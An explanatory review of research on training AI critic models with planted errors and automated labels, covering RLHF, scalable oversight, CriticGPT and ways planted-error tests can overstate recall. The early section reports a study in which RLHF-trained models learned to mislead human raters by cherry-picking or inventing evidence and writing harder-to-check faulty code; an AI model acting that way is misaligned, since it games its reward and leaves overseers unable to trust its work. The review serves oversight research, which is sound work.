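# Whether planted errors and automated labels can train AI critics to find flaws that people miss

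## Critics, planted errors and the limits of human evaluation

In AI safety research, a critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or an answer to a question, and points out its flaws. The work usually comes from another AI model. Developers want critics because people cannot check everything AI systems now produce, and they miss mistakes in what they do check. But a critic has to learn from examples whose flaws are already marked, and if people must find and mark them, the critic may miss the same kinds of flaws that people miss.

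One way round this is to plant errors. Whoever plants an error knows where it is, so nobody has to find it. It is an open question whether a critic trained on these examples, or on other labels that no person checked, can find flaws that people miss. It may learn to find only the kinds of error that people already know how to plant.

### Training from human feedback

Developers train most chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is useful because judging an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing a good one.

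Human ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. If a rater cannot see a mistake, RLHF rewards it as much as a correct answer, and further training can make such mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes each to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students ten minutes each to judge programs. After RLHF, approval of the model's outputs rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. When the model answered a question incorrectly, raters accepted the answer 41 to 47% of the time before RLHF and 65 to 70% afterwards. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' simple tests.

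These models were small (about seven billion parameters), and for the programs, the training signal was a substitute for human ratings. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on tests of that sort. The sizes of the effects may therefore not hold for current systems, but the mechanism probably does. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes it as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, since a more accurate model makes subtler mistakes, which are harder for raters to spot.

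Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. These methods include critics and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two well-known definitions of the problem. Amodei and co-authors (2016) described it as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and co-authors (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The first definition concerns limited attention and the second limited ability, so a method could reduce the attention people need to spend without helping them judge work beyond their ability.

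### What a critic does, and how to score it

A typical critic takes a question and an answer as input and writes comments on particular passages of the answer. CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained at OpenAI, works like this. In one of their examples, a user wants a function that opens files only inside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's function tests whether the file's path begins with those characters. The critic's comment points out that the test is insecure, because a directory with a similar name would pass it. (A folder named "/safedir2" is enough.)

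Critics that give a verdict or a score instead of comments are usually called verifiers. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

The two most important measures of a critic are its recall, which is the share of real flaws it catches, and its number of false alarms, which are reported flaws that don't exist or don't matter. Some papers call the first kind of false alarm hallucinated bugs and the second kind nitpicks. If a program contains four bugs and a critic makes five complaints, three of them right, the critic has a recall of three quarters and has raised two false alarms. Researchers also report precision, the share of complaints that are right, which here is three fifths.

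McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include a spurious one. The right balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms depends on how the critiques are used. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who built OpenAI's automated code reviewer, reason in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that a finding is worth showing to a programmer only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They accepted lower recall because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automatic checks during the training of a code-writing model, they preferred to tolerate more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes.

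Computing recall requires knowing all the real flaws, and for ordinary work nobody does. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on issues that people had already identified, and they acknowledge that this test cannot show whether a new finding is correct. Planted errors remove part of this difficulty, because whoever planted them knows what they are.

### Planted errors and natural errors

A natural error, such as ChatGPT's faulty path test, is a flaw that a person or model made while trying to do the task correctly. Researchers call an error on-policy if the model that made it is also the one being trained or reviewed. A planted error is a flaw added to the work on purpose. Papers also call such errors inserted, injected, seeded or tampered. The constructor is the person, program or other model that plants the error.

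Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to notice mistakes in its own working. Their paper, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, illustrates the procedure with a long multiplication problem, 1234 × 5678. A correct solution multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 in turn and adds up the results. Its first addition is "9872 + 86380 = 96252".

The constructor here is a short program. It looks for a column of the addition whose digits, with any carry, sum to 9 or 10, and swaps one total for the other. In the leftmost column, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9. The program replaces the 9 with 10, so it writes a 0 and carries an extra 1. The step becomes "9872 + 86380 = 106252".

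The program creates the label from its own edit, which makes it a label by construction. Because the program still has the original line, it can record which step is wrong, what kind of mistake it contains (a carry error) and what the right figure is, without anyone having to check the sum.

The label on a planted error is certain only if the original step was right and the edit really makes it wrong. Multiplication meets both conditions, but a long program may not. An edit intended as a bug may turn out to be harmless, and the original may contain natural errors that nobody noticed. Since the label covers only the edit, a critic that reports one of these natural errors could lose marks for a false alarm, even though its developers want it to find such errors.

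It is also possible that a critic's skill at detecting one set of errors may not transfer to another. A critic could learn to catch every planted carry error and still miss the errors that occur naturally when a model multiplies.

### Five sources of automated labels

Planting errors is one of several ways to obtain labels without a person judging each item. Labelling by hand is possible but laborious. PRM800K, a mathematics dataset from 2023, contains 800,000 human judgements of single solution steps (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *FindTheFlaws*). *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between fidelity and scale, in which hand labels are more faithful and automated labels are cheaper but bring errors of their own.

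| Source of the label | How the label arises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The constructor plants an error and records it | Work that was correct before the edit, and an edit that really breaks it |
| Running tests | A computer runs the program and compares its behaviour with what the tests require | Work that a machine can execute, and tests thorough enough to expose the flaw |
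| Reference answers | A program compares the final answer with a stored one | A correct answer to each problem, obtained in advance |
| Repeated sampling | A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the endings determine the step's label | A way to recognise a correct ending, and a model able to reach one |
| A model judge | A language model reads the work and gives a verdict | A judge whose verdicts are reliable on work of this kind |

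Repeated sampling can label the steps of a solution automatically. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a solution up to a certain step, had a model complete it eight times, and compared each final answer with the known correct one. If three of the eight completions are right, the step can receive a score of 3/8, or it can count as good because at least one completion succeeded. Both scores measure whether the step can still lead to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A model may recover from a wrong step, or fail after a right one because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. The method also depends on true final answers, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. Some researchers instead treat the most common answer among the samples as the correct one. That label can be wrong if the model makes the same mistake repeatedly,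 a danger that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

Constructing errors also lets researchers choose the kind of error and where in the solution it falls. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that repeated sampling gives them little control over either.

Automated labels still depend on people, who usually wrote the tests or worked out the reference answers. Even a formal proof checker, about the strictest test there is, establishes only that a proof is valid for the formal statement, not that the statement captures the theorem the mathematician intended. Yang and colleagues therefore ask which part of the process still needs human input, and their answer differs from method to method. An automated label can save a great deal of human labour without containing anything that people did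 not already know.

### Three meanings of "beyond human evaluation"

Papers on critics often say that AI work is moving beyond what people can evaluate. The phrase can describe three quite different situations.

The rater may lack time. Trębacz and colleagues start from the problem that coding systems produce more code than people can thoroughly review. Lack of time also made most of the reading-comprehension test in Wen and colleagues' study hard. Raters had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which was too little time to judge the answers. People could judge them with more time, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

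The rater may lack knowledge that somebody else has. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that act faster than a person can review from agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. The reviewers whom McAleese and colleagues paid had a median of five years' experience with Python and were hardly rushed, spending a median of about fifty minutes on each item, but some still did not know the particular software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues rank this second among the reasons why the reviewers missed bugs, after the shortness of their reviews. A programmer who used those libraries every day could presumably have settled many of these cases. Researchers create this situation deliberately in "sandwiching" experiments, which study a model that does better than unaided people but worse than experts, so that the experts can supply the correct answers. Recchia and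 colleagues give as an example the 2022 study by Bowman and co-authors, in which people who could consult a language model did better than either people or models alone.

In some cases, no available expert could settle whether a flaw is real, even with unlimited time and with the alleged flaw pointed out. Many flaws that everyone has missed, such as the "/safedir" mistake, are easy to confirm once someone mentions them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss harder cases, in which tasks have no clear criteria of success and human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect some future AI research to rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. Asking a better physicist would not have helped much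 in 1880, because physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and special relativity in 1905. OpenAI similarly concedes, in discussing CriticGPT, that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge extremely complex work correctly.

Results from hurried raters do not show whether critics can help with questions that no expert can settle. A critic that finds more flaws than a person given three minutes can save time, but the person might have found the same flaws in an hour. Sandwiching experiments go further by testing whether a critic can make up for knowledge that the raters lack. Their answer keys come from experts, however, so they cannot test questions that experts are unable to answer. The following sections identify whether each study tests raters who lack time, raters who lack knowledge, or questions that no expert can settle.

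## The argument for planted errors and the argument against

Testing whether a critic helps people judge difficult work requires test cases with known answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) said that these cases should be real tasks, that they should be too hard for people to judge unaided, and that somebody should know the right verdict. These requirements conflict, because people who can't judge a task can't supply the verdict. Leike's solution, which he credited to a colleague, was to take a real answer and make it worse. A researcher shows an evaluator either the original or the worsened version, chosen at random, and sees whether the evaluator finds the flaw.

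Leike proposed this mainly as a way to measure oversight methods, but the same pairs of answers can train a critic. In an interview with Daniel Filan later that year (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he discussed fine-tuning a model to tell the two versions apart. He preferred planted flaws to sandwiching experiments because sandwiching relies on experts, who are sometimes wrong. With planted flaws, he said, "the task can be arbitrarily hard".

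### The hopeful argument

As an argument about training critics, the idea has four premises:

1. Planting a flaw in a piece of work is easier than finding one that is already there.
2. A constructor can therefore label flaws that the same constructor would miss on review.
3. A critic trained on these labels learns a general skill of checking, and not only a list of planted flaws.
4. That skill works on natural errors.

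Planting an error is almost certainly easier than finding one. Someone can plant a bug in a thousand-line program by changing one "less than" to "less than or equal to". A reviewer has to consider every comparison, along with every other way the program could be wrong. Language models can plant errors in bulk. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, GPT-5 generated 9,154 errors in 623 papers, or about 15 per paper.

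Subtle flaws are harder to plant. Leike acknowledged in his talk that some of the flaws OpenAI paid people to put into summaries for an earlier study weren't hard to find. He suggested filtering out every planted flaw that human reviewers catch, which leaves the difficult ones but raises the cost of each.

The premise about labels mostly follows from the asymmetry. A programmer who made that one-character edit and forgot it would be no better at finding the bug a year later than any other reviewer, but the record made at the time of the edit would still identify it. The essay *Should we just be building more datasets?* suggests a way to select for such cases. A language model introduces subtle errors into arguments known to be correct, and the researcher keeps only the arguments in which the same model misses the error on review. Every example in the resulting dataset then has a label that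 the model could not have supplied by reviewing the argument.

In practice, some edits fail to produce a real flaw. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for planting errors in papers and having human annotators check the results. Some edits changed only part of a number and turned 5 × 10⁻⁶ into the meaningless "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Others inserted claims that the paper neither supported nor contradicted, so nobody could prove them wrong. Checks can remove many of these cases, though checking has drawbacks.

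Filan raised a more basic doubt, that if people must confirm that the edited version is worse, a critic might learn to report whatever *seems* like a problem to people. Leike replied that people can check the constructor's stated reason, which is much easier than finding the flaw. He then withdrew his description of these labels as "ground truth" and claimed only that researchers can become very confident in a label without making the flaw any easier for the critic to find. That seems right for a wrong carry in a sum, but less obviously so for a flaw in a research argument that few people can follow.

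The other two premises are empirical. *Should we just be building more datasets?* says that no one yet knows whether models have a latent error-finding skill that examples from several fields could bring out, but that this can be tested. A model might become very good at finding errors in mathematics but remain poor at finding them in philosophy or economics.

Leike's main reason for optimism is that a large model may already detect many flaws that it doesn't report. Fine-tuning can adjust every part of the model, so if the knowledge is anywhere inside, a modest number of examples should bring it out. He gave a deliberately unrealistic example in which a single neuron indicates whether code is bad. The number of examples needed to pick out that neuron would be about the base-2 logarithm of the number of neurons, or roughly 30 for a billion neurons. On this view, planted errors only have to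 train the critic to report what it already detects, not teach it what each kind of flaw looks like, and the habit of reporting could extend to kinds of error that nobody planted.

The optimistic reasoning doesn't help with kinds of flaws that the model doesn't already register. Success on planted examples also doesn't imply a general skill. For instance, the models that Wu and colleagues trained on planted arithmetic errors recognised those errors far more often than they recognised their own.

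### Errors that people can plant, find or fail to imagine

The disagreement is easier to see by comparing three sets of errors: those that constructors can plant, those that raters can find, and those that models make. Suppose a field has sixteen kinds of error, distributed as follows.

| Kinds of error | Models make them | Constructors can plant them | Raters can find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
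| 3–4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5–10 | Yes | No | No |
| 11–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 13–16 | No | Yes | No |

Constructors can plant ten kinds of error here, including the only four that raters can find. Planting therefore covers many kinds that human review misses, in line with the hopeful argument. But constructors can plant only four of the ten kinds that models make. A critic that learned exactly what constructors planted would find kinds 3 and 4, which raters miss, but would overlook the six kinds that models make and constructors can't plant.

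Optimists expect a critic trained on planted errors to also get better at finding errors of kinds 5–10, while sceptics expect its skill to stop at or near the planted kinds. Both sides predict that critics will beat human raters on planted errors, so that result doesn't settle the disagreement.

Older research on bug detection suggests that planted and real errors only partly overlap. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), detectors trained on real bugs did worse on planted bugs than detectors trained on planted ones. This may be because the real bugs came from different software projects, or because real bugs are different in nature. Two of the planting tools were not designed to imitate real bugs.

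The errors that models make also change over time, so planted errors that match one generation of models could match the next one badly. Training a model against a critic would probably favour mistakes that the critic misses, just as training on human approval favours mistakes that raters miss. Even without such training, stronger models can be harder to check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

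### How a planted test can overstate recall

A test made of planted errors can hide this gap. Suppose that 70% of natural errors resemble the planted ones and that a critic catches 90% of them. The other 30% are unlike anything constructors planted, and the critic catches 10% of those. Its recall on natural errors is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66.

The critic catches 66% of natural errors but 90% of the planted errors in a test set. If a new model makes more unfamiliar errors, so that only 40% of its errors resemble the planted ones, the critic's recall on natural errors drops to 42%. Its score on the planted test stays at 90% because the test hasn't changed.

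Training can even make a critic worse while its test score improves. Suppose the same critic caught 70% of both planted and natural errors before training. Its score on the planted test then rises to 90%, but its recall on natural errors falls to 66% because it has stopped reporting the unfamiliar ones. These numbers are invented, but McAleese and colleagues observed something similar. The version of CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It still did better than a comparably trained ChatGPT on both planted and natural bugs, so the narrowing did not cancel the gains in that case.

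He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, measured a much larger gap with an older kind of model. They trained a detector on randomly planted bugs to find places where a program uses the wrong variable. It was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the planted test bugs with real ones from GitHub, recall dropped by 56% and precision by 7%. When they also added a large amount of bug-free code to imitate an ordinary codebase, precision fell to 3%.

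That last fall has a separate cause, the rarity of real bugs. An estimate cited by He and colleagues puts the rate at about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, whereas datasets of planted bugs usually contain equal numbers of each. A detector that wrongly flags one correct program in a hundred looks excellent on a balanced test, but in ordinary code it would raise about 20 false alarms for every buggy program.

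These detectors were far smaller than current language models and handled a few narrow types of bug. Their results show that the gap can be very large, but not how large it is for a critic that starts from a strong general model, which might recognise many kinds of error before special training.

### Constructors plant only what they can think of

Many planting schemes begin with a list of error types. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, plants twelve errors per paper, covering four types (general, mathematical, numerical and citation) at three levels of severity. It acknowledges that this scheme may not reflect the errors that occur naturally. A critic trained on errors from such a list might learn to find only the types on the list.

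Some natural errors are hard to plant even when the constructor knows about them. *Should we just be building more datasets?* gives the example of arguments in which every step seems reasonable but slight errors add up to an absurd conclusion. No single edit creates such an argument, and the flaw may have no exact location to record. McAleese and colleagues did not study a similar kind of error in code, bugs spread over many lines.

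Models may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and calls the file "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a person planting errors would be unlikely to include it. Some indirect evidence suggests that model-written work poses different problems for critics. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer caught more of the known issues in human-written code than in model-written code.

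The best reply is to make planting adversarial. McAleese and colleagues gave their constructors access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler and harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. Because constructors have to look for bugs the current critic misses, they can't keep planting the same few. But they can still plant only errors they can imagine, and the errors hardest for a critic to find aren't necessarily the ones models usually make.

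Leike also suggested letting AI systems plant the flaws, since these should be closer to the flaws that AI systems really produce. He thought the planting model should be as strong as the model used for oversight. *FLAWS* takes a step in this direction by having a language model pick out a paper's central claims and devise an error that undermines one of them, rather than work from a fixed list. Wu and colleagues doubt that this escapes the problem entirely, because writing and refining the instructions for such a model starts to look a lot like designing an error-planting program by hand.

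Better instructions also can't get a model to plant every kind of error. To plant an error, the model must know that the altered version is wrong, but many natural errors arise because the model doesn't know that what it wrote is wrong. A model that wrongly believes a library function returns sorted results will write faulty code with it, but will never choose that code as a bug to plant. A different constructor could plant the error if it knew how the function works, which is a reason to use several kinds of constructor. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws written by experts may cover some errors that adversarial training misses.

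A researcher could test the objection by having constructors plant ten kinds of error, training a critic on nine of them, and measuring its recall on natural examples of the tenth before and after training. If recall on the tenth kind rises nearly as much as on the others, the constructors' imagination doesn't limit the critic much. If it doesn't rise, the objection is correct, at least for that critic and that kind of work.

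### Critics may learn the traces of editing

Planting an error can leave signs that have nothing to do with the error itself. A replaced sentence may differ in style from its neighbours, or a changed variable name may break a pattern that the rest of the program follows. A critic could learn to detect that somebody has altered the work without learning what is wrong with it. Such a critic would score well on planted errors but be useless on natural ones, because nobody inserted them.

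A listener at Leike's talk raised this objection, and Leike largely accepted it. He said that planted flaws should resemble natural ones, that removing misleading clues could be quite difficult, and that nobody yet knew how much the problem would matter in practice. He added that the problem might be worse when the same model plants and reviews, because it would recognise the sort of flaw it tends to introduce. His two recommendations therefore conflict, because a strong model may plant more realistic errors but may also recognise them as its own when it reviews.

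*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) reports an extreme case. The first version of its planting program inserted sentences that named the flaw, and the detector searched for the same phrases, so its perfect detection rate was meaningless. The revised program deletes the section, figure or table that supplies necessary evidence, or rewrites a passage to describe a faulty study design without using any of those phrases. An automatic check fails if one of the phrases reappears. This detector was programmed to match keywords, but a critic trained on examples could learn the same shortcut on its own. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* guards against a simpler version of the problem by rejecting planted errors that look like typing mistakes.

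Researchers can test for traces of editing by training a classifier to distinguish edited work from unedited work. McAleese and colleagues did this for CriticGPT's data. Small classifiers did poorly at identifying programs with planted bugs, and larger ones did steadily better. The small classifiers' poor results rule out the crudest traces, but the larger ones' success is ambiguous because they could have been detecting traces of the edit or finding the bug itself.

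In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so in those cases they can't have been relying only on the clues that the classifier used. CriticGPT also has to describe the bug. A trace left by the planting may help a critic locate the bug, but it doesn't supply the explanation. Verifiers that give only a score can more easily rely on traces alone.

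Even when traces exist, a model may not use them. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) tested this with synthetic data for training models by reinforcement learning. A classifier could detect signs that the material was synthetic, but a separate experiment found no measurable difference in how much models relied on those signs as a shortcut. The paper therefore recommends testing what models do with a trace before redesigning a dataset to remove it. This result comes from one set of training data, so it doesn't establish that critics in general ignore traces, but it does mean that detecting traces with a classifier isn't enough to support the objection.

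Harmless edits would directly test whether the critic detects flaws or only traces of editing. The same constructors would rename variables, reword sentences and rearrange code without breaking anything, and the researcher would count how often the critic flagged these changes. If it flagged harmless edits about as often as harmful ones, it would be detecting editing. If it didn't flag the harmless edits and named the flaw in the others, traces of editing could not explain much of its success.

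### Flawed originals count as clean

Both objections so far concern the planted errors, but the unedited originals can also mislead a critic. Training needs examples of good work as well as bad, or the critic will learn to flag everything, and the easiest source of good examples is the originals. Usually nobody has established that they are free of flaws. For their first phase of training, for instance, He and colleagues took their examples of correct programs from software projects in which their search had turned up no real bugs. It is reasonable to assume that most of these programs are correct, but some may contain bugs that the search missed.

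Suppose someone building a dataset copies 1,000 programs and plants one bug in each copy. The dataset labels all 1,000 originals as clean, but 100 of them already contain a race condition that nobody has noticed, a bug that appears only when two processes run in a certain order. When the critic reports one of these race conditions in an original, training treats the report as a false alarm, so those 100 examples teach the critic not to report race conditions.

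The damage is greater if the edited copies also have labels that look complete. The same race conditions are present in 100 of the copies, which are labelled only with the planted bug. A perfect critic would make 1,200 correct reports, one for each planted bug and one for each appearance of a race condition. Scoring against the labels would count 200 of these reports as false alarms, giving a precision of 83%. A critic that caught every planted bug and ignored race conditions would score 100%, so training on this score favours the worse critic.

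One wrong label in ten might be tolerable if the mistakes were random. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that random verifier errors mostly slow a model's learning, whereas systematic errors tied to particular inputs can gradually reduce its accuracy. The studies it reviews are of models that solve problems, so they apply to critics only by analogy. But the mislabelled flaws in the example are certainly not random, because they are the ones that got past whatever review the originals received. Those are the flaws developers most want a critic to find.

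Published papers have the same weakness when used as clean examples. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used language models to look for objective mistakes, such as invalid proofs and wrong formulas, in papers that leading machine-learning venues had accepted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* still uses unedited papers to count false positives.

Developers can reduce the problem by having experts check the originals, as Recchia and colleagues did when they assembled correct solutions alongside flawed ones, though any flaws the experts miss will remain. Developers can also train the critic to prefer the original over the edited copy. This relies only on Leike's original claim that the edited answer is worse than the original, which can be true even if the original is bad. Such training avoids falsely teaching the critic that the original is flawless, but it also doesn't teach the critic when work is good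 enough to pass without comment, so comparisons can't completely replace clean examples. Human ratings of critiques help as well, because a rater who sees a correct complaint about an unplanted flaw may be able to confirm and reward it.

Adding natural errors to the training data is a more general remedy, and it addresses the other two objections too. He and colleagues trained their detectors first on about 150,000 planted bugs of each type and then on a few hundred real ones, mixed with at least tens of thousands of programs with no known bug. Both phases were necessary, and combining them gave worse results. A small number of natural errors can therefore help a lot after a detector has trained on many planted ones. But the real bugs came from each project's history of corrections, so all of them had already been found. They include bugs that the original programmers missed and noticed only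 later, perhaps when the program failed, but not bugs that nobody has noticed.

Researchers could measure the harm from flawed originals with an experiment. They would start with programs that had passed unusually thorough checks and make three versions of the set, hiding one kind of bug in 0%, 5% or 10% of the programs and labelling every program clean. They would then train a critic on each version and compare the critics' recall for that kind of bug in natural code. If recall barely changed, developers could accept some unnoticed flaws in their originals. If recall fell as the share of hidden bugs rose, developers would know roughly how carefully to check the originals before planting errors in them.

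## Experiments in which people planted the errors

OpenAI researchers published two experiments with human-planted errors, in 2022 and 2024. The models they used are now several generations old, but the experiments remain useful because both compared critics with people doing the same job. In the later one, the researchers also trained a critic on bugs that people had planted and reported where it failed.

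### Misleading summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary, for example, gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was part of a video game. The model learned by imitating about 15,000 critiques written by paid workers. The researchers tested it on summaries in which people had planted flaws.

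For this test, a worker wrote an honest summary of a text and then a misleading one, with a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice. The misleading summary might contradict something the text only implied, or leave out an important detail. The worker also wrote down what the flaw was. Other workers then looked for problems in the summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques, and had no time limit. Those with critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone, and didn't take noticeably longer.

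Workers who saw the critiques reported about 50% more problems in ordinary summaries too, but they might have been accepting bad critiques. The intended flaws in the misleading summaries were definitely there, so finding them more often was a real improvement. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged 71% of the assisted workers' complaints valid, against 73% for the unassisted workers, so the extra complaints were about as accurate as the others.

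The task was easy, though. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluating a summary takes only about ten minutes. The critic had also learned from the same group of workers it was helping, and Saunders and colleagues thought it was unlikely to write a critique that none of those workers would have written. It probably helped mostly by pointing out flaws that the workers had missed through inattention.

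In the same paper, the researchers tested whether a model can explain all the flaws it detects. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the summary with the lower estimate. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the problems were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious problem. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, which suggests that the model detected some flaws it couldn't explain. This gap did not shrink as the models grew.

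That result fits Leike's hope that models already detect flaws they don't report, but it could have other explanations. An estimate can rest on clues such as writing style, which may show that a careless person wrote the summary without revealing the error. The gap was also reversed for addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. The critics in the CriticGPT study caught many planted bugs that a yes-or-no classifier had confidently missed, so such a classifier's score is not an upper limit on what a critic can explain.

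In an appendix that they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues also argue that a critic might find flaws that people don't know about. Their example is a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People asked to label programs as secure or insecure will mark the vulnerable ones as secure, and a detector trained on those labels will learn to do the same. But people might recognise the vulnerability if someone pointed it out. A model trained to predict which critiques people will confirm could therefore learn to point it out, even though the vulnerability appears in none of its training labels.

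The argument works only if the critic can write complaints no person has written before and a person can tell whether they are right. A critic trained by imitation is unlikely to write such complaints. A critic trained by reinforcement learning, which McAleese and colleagues used two years later, can write them because it is rewarded for complaints that raters prefer and doesn't have to copy what they wrote.

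### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT it criticised both came from the GPT-4 family of models. Its training had five steps:

1. A contractor edited a program that ChatGPT had written, adding a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the edited program three times to check that it missed the bug at least once.
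3. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
5. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Data collection took several months, and during that time the researchers twice replaced the critic that the contractors' bugs had to get past. For many bugs that critic was ordinary ChatGPT, and for many others it was an early CriticGPT.

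The contractor's description of the bug served mainly to make the rankings more reliable, and was not used directly in the reward. When contractors compared critiques of unedited programs, they often disagreed about which was better. Style influenced them, they struggled to check obscure claims, and they could easily fail to notice that a critique had missed something important. When they knew about a bug, they could at least see which critiques had caught it, and their agreement improved significantly. They still ranked each critique as a whole, so they could rank a critique higher for correctly identifying another bug.

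After training, the researchers added a search procedure to get longer critiques. They forced the critic to begin a comment by quoting a passage of the program, sampled four continuations, and kept the two that the reward model scored highest. They then forced another quotation from each of those two, and repeated the process for four rounds in all. The first round gives 4 critiques and each later round gives 8, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

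reward-model score + *λ* × number of quoted passages,

where *λ* sets how much the procedure favours length. A higher *λ* produces critiques that catch more bugs and raise more false alarms, so a developer can change the balance without retraining the critic. The main results use a middle setting that gives about four comments per critique.

### What the critic caught

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs kept out of its training. It caught many more of them than contractors who reviewed the same programs, and raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code, look things up and decline programs they didn't want to review. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were representative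 of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

Training on planted bugs explains only part of this advantage, because ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. Comparing the two models gives a better measure of what the training added. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT on planted bugs, even when CriticGPT didn't use the search procedure.

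Planted bugs like those in its training are the easiest test for CriticGPT, so the researchers also tested it on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human rater had pointed out. On these, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. The paper gives an interval of 60.5 to 65.1%, but at an unusually low confidence level of 69%. At the usual 95%, the interval would be roughly 58 to 67%. CriticGPT also beat ChatGPT in 63% of comparisons, the result OpenAI chose for its announcement.

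These percentages, including the 63%, measure how often people preferred a critique, not what share of the bugs it found. A critique can win a comparison because it finds a serious bug, but also because it is clearer or contains fewer trivial complaints, and a tie counts as half a win. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a later paper on automatic code checking, describes CriticGPT's reported quantity as "a preference or a per-critique comparison".

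To test whether the planted bugs were necessary, the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unedited programs. These critics did much worse on planted bugs, as expected, and also on natural ones. This is the study's most direct evidence that planting helps a critic find natural errors. But GPT-4, which belongs to the same model family as the critics, did the scoring instead of human raters. The cause is also uncertain. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics did worse because contractors agreed less about unedited programs, which made the reward model less accurate. If so, planting helped by giving raters something definite to agree on, and the critic may not have learned much from the particular bugs. Having experts confirm natural bugs before the ranking might then have produced the same benefit, though it would have cost more.

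### Answers that a rater had called flawless

The most relevant result for errors that people miss came from answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". A version of CriticGPT without the search procedure criticised each answer. Whenever it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Most of the answers did not involve code, although the critic had trained on code.

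For comparison, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing any critique, and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

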